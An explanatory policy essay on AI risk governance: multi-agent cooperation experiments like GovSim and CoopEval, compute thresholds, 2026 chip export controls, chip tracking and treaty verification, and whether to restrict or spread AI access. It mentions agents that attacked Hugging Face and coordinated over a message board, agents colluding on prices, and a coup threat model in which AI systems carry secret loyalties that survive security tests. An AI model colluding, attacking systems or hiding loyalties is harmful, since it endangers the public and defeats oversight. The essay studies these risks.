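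- **Identity and accountability.** A business that deals with an AI agent may not know whom it works for. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose agent IDs, ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, and ways to report or reverse harmful actions. An ID would not show whether an honest owner's agent was following planted instructions.
- **Groups of agents.** Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents, where tests of single models would miss it. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade under rules on audits and reputation, with limits on what passes into the wider economy.
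- **Human influence.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and support. As AI replaces both, that pressure weakens even if no AI system rebels. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, and studying how to align whole social systems as well as single models.

### Five agents and a lake

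*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses.

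From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month forever. That is 10 tons a month per agent, or 120 tons each over a 12-month run. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model, for a total of 15 runs per model. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

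| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average total per agent (120 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Seven other models in the main comparison also had a survival rate of zero. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a reproduction by another team, largely confirmed the results, including the advantage of larger models.

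When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents of the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by about 22%. When the agents could talk, most of their conversation was negotiation, and they usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

Adding a single sentence, which stated that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount there would be less next month, helped even more. This applies a test from moral philosophy called universalization, which considers what would happen if everybody did the same. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so some of the gain may come from not having to calculate it. Models that had to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

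The cooperation was fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months and then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

GovSim is an easier problem than a race between AI developers, because an agent that overfishes eventually loses more than it gained. Suppose that in the first month four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The 40 tons left grow to 80, so the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. If everyone then keeps to 8, the fifth agent has gained 10 tons but loses 2 in each of the remaining 11 months, or 22 in total. Much of the overfishing was therefore due to poor foresight, which better reasoning can correct. A developer that wins a decisive lead may never face a similar loss.

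### Results with 2026 models

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) changed the fishing game so that agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent also had to catch 7 units a round or draw on its savings, and it dropped out if it could do neither. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5, five times each under each set of conditions.

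| Fish supply | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for all five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declines until it no longer covers everyone's needs, but early surpluses could fill the gap | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Declines further, so that fishing alone cannot feed everyone | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row could be due to chance once we account for the six comparisons Rehm made. Results also varied widely by model. Without laws and with enough fish, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The rules differ from those of 2024, so these rates do not show whether models have improved.

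In the hardest setting, a starting reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did letting the models reason for longer. All five agents stayed in the group in ten of the eleven successful runs with the reserve, whereas every successful run with longer reasoning involved removing members.

Agents voting on laws usually rejected those that removed an agent, but the result depended heavily on how the law was presented. In a controlled test, a law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later. Most voters had noticed the delayed removal, since two-thirds of the reasons they wrote for those votes mentioned it. Agents that write their own rules may therefore approve harm to a member if the ballot doesn't show who will suffer.

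Other 2026 experiments changed who held power. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), and report that elected leaders raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. Voters mostly chose candidates whom the researchers had instructed to care about the group, and real voters may not identify such candidates so easily. Frontier developers and states are far from equal in power, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested inequality in a similar game for four agents. Equal agents kept the shared pool nearly full, whereas unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse.

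Models can also fail by being too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could choose between two options or wait, and a group could finish up to eight jobs. When Opus agents all saw the same record of past successes, nearly all of them chose the same option, and the groups finished 6.0 jobs on average. When each Gemini agent also received a private number, the average for Gemini groups rose from 4.9 to 7.4, but this did not help Opus groups. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews studies that likewise found that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

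### Changing the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that make cooperation in the interest of even selfish agents. One of its games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A contract between the players could, for example, require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that player 1.5.

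| Your choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better in both cases. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of rule with six models, each instructed to maximise its own points. The scores below run from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). In the last column, simulated users kept switching to whichever models earned the most.

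| Rule | Mixed group of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation: players change partners but see their records | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition: the same players meet again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator: players can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract: players agree on payments | 80% | 100% |

Without any rule, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least.

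### Whether a technical fix can reach structure

People can use the same skills and contracts to collude. If the two players are shops and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the contract earns each shop 1 more than a price war would. If customers pay 3 more in total, the shops and customers together are worse off by 1, but the table doesn't include the customers' loss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated, by sharing information on their improvised message board.

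Dafoe and colleagues anticipated the objection that tools for cooperation could also help AI agents collude. One reply is to build tools that work only when agreements can be inspected. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, and a company that runs contracts between AI agents could do the same if it can read them. This would not be enough, because repeated interaction needs no outside enforcer and still produced almost full cooperation in CoopEval. Research on detecting collusion therefore has to keep pace with research on cooperation. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger discuss the possible side effects of every research direction they list, which would be a useful practice here.

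A second objection is that providing a tool does not make parties willing to use it. Tewolde and colleagues note that even with the new rules, everyone defecting and rejecting every contract remains a stable outcome, because no player gains by changing strategy alone. CoopEval also enforced every contract automatically, whereas real parties need someone with the power to collect the payment.

The reply is that tools can remove reasons for refusing, such as distrust. Reliable checks on rivals would be enough for the containment measure in the previous section, and chip-based verification might serve a similar purpose for limits on training. Tools also widen the choice of rules. Shah and colleagues point out that if developers can align a model to any target, regulators can hold them to standards too vague to write as code, such as not misleading customers. That helps only where some government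 already wants to regulate. If a state prefers winning the race to any agreement, better tools will probably change little.

The third objection is that developers may adopt only what is profitable. Tewolde and colleagues similarly note that training models to be kinder depends on willing companies and users. In their results, models that cooperated without any protection lost out as users switched away from them, but the same pressure favoured cooperation once the rules made it profitable. A researcher can therefore influence selfish developers by changing what is profitable, if somebody is in a position to introduce the new rules.

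Agent IDs could spread as HTTPS did if a few large shops, banks or app stores turned away agents without an ID. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors, but many site owners did not bother with it. Free certificates then cut the cost, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label sites without HTTPS "not secure", which gave even owners who cared little about security a reason to switch.

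### How to judge a project

The most useful question about a project of this kind is which incentive it would change, and for whom. The answers in this table are judgments.

| Project | Incentive it would change | For whom | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared oversight of an AI system | Less to fear from a rival's success | Developers and states that are behind | A leader willing to share control |
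| Contracts between agents | Breaking a promise costs more than it earns | Owners of the agents | An enforcer that rejects deals harmful to outsiders |
| Agent IDs | Owners pay for the harm their agents do | People and companies that run agents | Liability law, and businesses that turn away unidentified agents |
| Controlled markets for agents | Misbehaviour costs an agent its access to trade | Owners of the agents | A market too valuable to leave |
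| Measures of human influence | None directly, though they can show voters what they are losing | Politicians | Voters who react |
| Training a model to cooperate | None, unless other rules protect it from exploitation | Nobody | One of the rules above |

It also helps to consider what happens if only one party adopts the tool. A developer that trains its model to make concessions loses to rivals that don't, so the project depends on an agreement among developers that it cannot produce. A bank that requires IDs from agents may lose some customers but suffers less fraud, so it might adopt the system alone. That would give the owners of agents a reason to register, even those with no interest in safety.

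## Limits on computing power as a remedy for all three

No one can make developers or states adopt many of the tools in the last section. Governments may be able to enforce limits on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, and a government that controls their supply can attach conditions to it.

### Why chips are easier to govern than other inputs

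Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why regulators can govern compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need big data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on.
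- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Very few firms supply it.

The paper rates each input to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties. The ratings are judgments.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
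| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only builder of the machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips most developers use.

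Sastry and colleagues also argue that regulating how companies use finished models would not be enough. Thieves can run stolen weights without oversight, so regulators need to know about the most dangerous models while developers are still training them.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes

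10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips would finish in about 96 days. The chips and supporting equipment would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes, which is hard to hide.

| Size of run | Chip-days | Time on 30,000 chips | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 96 days | 10.6 years |
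| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 10 days | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 1 day | 39 days |

The last column uses 750 chips because a US rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre provide up to about that much computing power to Chinese companies without a licence.

### Three uses of the same lever

| Framing | How policymakers use compute | Who has to cooperate | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
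| Misuse | Keep chips from hostile states, companies and groups | Chip makers, dealers and data-centre operators | Smuggling, or renting chips through an intermediary |
| Accident | Require extra care with models that took more than a set amount of compute to train | Developers | Reaching the same capability with less training |
| Structural | Count chips to check that nobody exceeds an agreed limit | Rival states | Chips that inspectors don't know about |

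Some laws already use computing power to decide which models need precautions against accidents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, and their laws rely more on disclosure.

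A threshold of this kind is a crude guide to danger, but developers know in advance whether they will cross it because they have to budget for the chips. Nobody can test a model's behaviour that early. To correct errors, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model doesn't.

### Export controls in 2026

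The United States loosened its policy on selling chips to China in January 2026 and tightened it in November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had normally refused licences for advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions including sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote users.

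The offer seems to have had limited appeal. David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By late November Nvidia had stopped selling the chip under licence, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

A company that cannot buy chips can still rent them in another country and use them over the internet. BIS released a rule against this on 16 November, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant"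 at 12 million units of total processing performance.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Twelve million TPP is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

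The rule has several other important parts:

- The threshold covers data centres that share work over a network as if they were one.
- It applies to chips already abroad. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, an operator that later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold needs permission.
- Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
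- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

In the press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and helping to protect America's lead in the AI race. The first aim fits the misuse framing, while the second is part of the competition that worries people who take the structural view. Moolenaar also said the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to China. That goes further than the rule, under which officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

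China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. China supplies minerals that chip makers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

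### Finding chips after the sale

Export controls also fail if buyers pass chips on. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026), a technology vendor's account, describes a smuggling case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors unsealed the case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. At about $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 5,300 chips, which would take a year and a half to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Six shipments of that size would supply enough chips for the 30,000-chip data centre above.

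US prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, over alleged chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the case became a political scandal in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia has called the diversion found so far "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. But investigators can count only the chips they discover, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls.

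The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Regulators could choose inspections, declarations by companies or signals from the chips. Systems that use signals usually have trusted servers time how long a chip takes to reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the distance allows.

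In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Within weeks, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips' location. It is now hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though it remains unproven against determined smugglers.

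The bill has other weaknesses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections. Owners who know when inspectors are coming could move chips beforehand, so visits should be unannounced. The government would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the system would locate a diverted chip but could not switch it off. Foster plans to propose that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they start.

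In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines. None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

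### Checking an agreed limit

An agreement between rivals to limit training requires inspectors to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors first confirm the number and type of chips in each data centre and exclude those that could not support a large run. For the rest, they could repeat part of the declared work and see whether the results match, or classify the work from measurements of the chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also monitor power, heat and network traffic. It would allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, because large-scale training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does.

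Inspectors can detect large-scale cheating by checking a small sample of a state's declared work. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them for the 96-day run above. About 30% of its declared work is then false. If inspectors repeat ten randomly chosen pieces, the chance that all ten are genuine is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so they would catch the state about 97% of the time. A state that cheated with 1% of its chips would pass the same inspection about 90% of the time, but its run would take almost eight years.

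This calculation assumes that inspectors can repeat the work exactly and know about every chip. If a state has 30,000 undeclared chips, inspectors have no records of them to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce such agreements, covers only AI accelerators, not consumer GPUs. It also omits legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to be the main obstacles between the United States and China.

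### Denying chips to a partner you need to inspect

Verification requires China to declare its data centres and admit inspectors. Denying China chips makes both harder to secure. Some Chinese companies will smuggle chips, and those chips will not appear on any register that an agreement could use. Sastry and colleagues warn of "decoupling", in which countries facing controls develop their own supply. If Chinese factories made enough chips for frontier training, inspectors could no longer estimate the world's total supply from TSMC's output.

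Location tracking could help enforce either export controls or a treaty, but it matters who receives the data. A tracker that reports to the US government helps enforce export controls, whereas China would want some control over a tracker used for a treaty. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, so China is unlikely to trust an American device without examining it.

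Denying China chips might also make an agreement easier to reach. If China wants American chips badly enough, the United States could offer them in return for inspections. The January rule tried a modest version of this bargain by letting buyers have chips if they accepted checks. If Sacks was right that China rejected the H200, China did not want that chip enough to agree to much in return.

Chip controls have not ended talks between the United States and China so far. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect, and in its account of the meeting China called for more coordination on AI safety. The two governments had already agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But notification requires much less trust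 than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so denying rivals computing power has an uncertain effect on safety. If export controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the controls also raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Denial therefore makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

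Control over chips can also concentrate power, a risk Sastry and colleagues list. If every advanced chip had to check a licence before starting, the government that issued the licences could shut down AI in other countries. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Rival states might accept shared approval more readily than an American licence, but the United States would then lose the unilateral control that makes chips attractive as a way to deny computing power to others.

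### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This table shows how many chips a developer would need to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 96 days of training if either the lowest or highest rate continued.

| Yearly improvement | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
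|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 60 times | 30,000 | 500 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

The requirement would fall below 750 chips in a little over three years at the slow rate, or in 11 months at the fast rate. A government would need very different policies for each, and it doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth. *The Closing Window* accepts that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

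Regulators can lower their thresholds, but each reduction brings in more developers and more harmless models. Defenders of thresholds also point out that better algorithms help the companies with the most chips too, so the largest training runs should still produce new capabilities first. A threshold would then cover the resulting models while nobody yet knows how they might fail. This is a good reason to keep thresholds as a remedy for accidents, but a weaker one for misuse, since an attacker may need only a model as dangerous as last year's.

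Export controls could make computing thresholds lose their effect faster. A company short of chips has a strong incentive to find more efficient methods, and if it publishes them, developers everywhere can train more capable models without crossing a threshold.

### More compute after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, which is the compute used each time the model runs. For example, they can let it reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of four units of inference compute to one of training compute, and predicts that the balance will shift further towards inference.

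*Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing thresholds ignore inference. In its example, a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model samples and reasons repeatedly. The second model would fall below both the European and American thresholds. Developers can also fine-tune existing models, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

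*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training compute and their compute per answer. Suppose compute per answer gets half the weight of training compute. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁵ per answer scores 26 + 7.5 = 33.5. One that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁹ per answer scores 24 + 9.5, also 33.5. A regulator using this score would treat the two alike, whereas a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers only the first. But customers can change the compute per answer after release, so a developer may not know its model's score in advance.

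Export controls are less affected by this shift because they limit access to chips whatever their use. The November rule is based on a data centre's capacity, so it restricts a Chinese company's large-scale inference as well as its training, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. Chip controls still do little against a single person who has a copy of a model's weights and can run the model on a few machines.

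### Training in many places at once

Distributed training threatens verification most directly. A developer could split the 30,000-chip run among 40 sites with 750 chips each, and inspectors might dismiss every site as too small. Distant sites exchange data slowly, so this would currently slow training or waste computing power. But reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of training, needs fewer exchanges between sites. As methods improve, limits on connections between chips would also become a less reliable way to prevent training.

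The November rule partly addresses this problem by adding up the capacity of linked data centres. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a customer that rented a little capacity from each of 40 unrelated companies and coordinated the work itself. Morrison Foerster identified the method of adding up capacity as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments to BIS.

Registering each chip at the factory would be a stronger defence, because splitting a cluster does not reduce the number of chips. An inspector who can account for nearly all the world's chips needs to worry only about the missing ones, however many buildings they are in. The register depends on a few cooperative firms continuing to make the chips.

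Counting chips will not help with small, specialised models. The drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules in 2021 needed far less compute than any of these thresholds.

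## Restricting access to AI or spreading it widely

The remedies for misuse and for structural risk conflict most sharply over who should have strong AI. Chip controls, vetting and guarded weights reduce the number of people who could do harm with a dangerous model. They also leave the strongest models with a few companies and governments, which might use them to gain unchecked control over everyone else. Such a concentration of power would be a structural risk.

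### The argument for fewer hands

Restricting access makes most sense where attacking is easier than defending and a single user can harm many people. An engineered virus meets both conditions. One person could start an epidemic, but defenders would have to detect it, develop a vaccine and distribute it across whole countries.

Suppose a model has 300 million users, and 1 in 10 million of them wants to cause mass death and could do so with the model's help. That makes 30 attackers. If the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If they had a 99% chance of stopping each one, it would still be about 26%. Keeping the model from most users would instead reduce the number of attackers.

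In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that present defences would not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is nonproliferation, a strict regime to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. She attributes the clearest version of that conclusion to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments and companies to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and add safeguards.

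### The argument for more hands

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI more capable than humans could remove this protection in several ways:

- Political or military leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- The heads of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty to themselves, which might survive security tests and take effect after the armed forces adopt the systems.
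- A small group could have exclusive use of AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

Access control can make the last of these more likely, because it determines who has exclusive use. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share the strongest capabilities with several independent parties, but not with the general public. They also ask developers to write rules against assisting a coup, enforce them even against their own leaders, and audit models for secret loyalties. Developers should protect their systems from tampering and tell outsiders what the systems can do. They want governments to oversee the developers and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

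A simple calculation supports this middle position. Suppose that any single holder of a very powerful AI has a 5% chance of trying to seize control with it, and that one honest holder is enough to stop the others. With three independent holders, the chance that all three try is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Going from three holders to 300 million would add almost no protection against a takeover but would multiply the number of potential attackers by 100 million. The result depends heavily on whether the holders are independent. If one government can give orders to all three, they count as a single holder.

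Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer wider access for other reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", where resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The essay also proposes making it "a first-rate policy goal" to reduce uncertainty about AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

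Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They make three main points against nonproliferation:

- It depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls can concentrate on enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. If somebody finds a cheaper way to train models, a society that has relied on restriction will have few other defences.
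- It tends to grow. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would eventually have to control open weights, then ordinary access to capable models, and perhaps what researchers may publish.
- Societies have coped with dangerous tools before. Software that finds flaws automatically has outperformed people for years, and it is freely available. Defenders adopted it and had an advantage, since they know their own systems better than attackers do.

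The last point is weaker than it looks, because a program that finds a flaw does not plan and carry out an attack, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at risk. They also concede that resilience requires many public bodies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. This is a problem for their proposal, because resilience will not protect anyone if the government cannot deliver it.

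The two arguments for spreading AI support each other less than they seem to. The danger of an AI-enabled coup is greatest if AI soon outperforms people at almost everything, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Someone who accepts their forecast has less reason to fear such a coup. Someone who expects far more powerful AI has more reason to fear concentrated power, but also more reason to worry about giving everyone access to that AI.

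### How long a restriction lasts

Toner distinguishes between restricting the frontier, meaning whatever the strongest models can do at a given time, and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a virus. Training a frontier model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can watch the few companies that can afford it. A fixed capability becomes cheaper and more widely available over time, even if only one company has it at first. Toner estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

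She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell every year. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

Restricting access to a closed model's capabilities works at most until open-weight models match them, because anyone can run those without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability, using an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the lag on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight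 models* gives a separate estimate for cyber skill.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, for recent models in 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

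It is unclear from these figures whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, but Epoch's later cyber estimate uses a different measure, so the two can't be compared directly. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the gap could be nearly eight months rather than four. Even so, all of these estimates are under a year.

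Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its spread. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and building factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. She presents these as a sketch for experts to improve. She also supports limited delays in releasing new capabilities and better forecasts of which ones are coming, because both lengthen the buffer.

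Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) took a similar position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They noted that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. To complement restriction, they proposed measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

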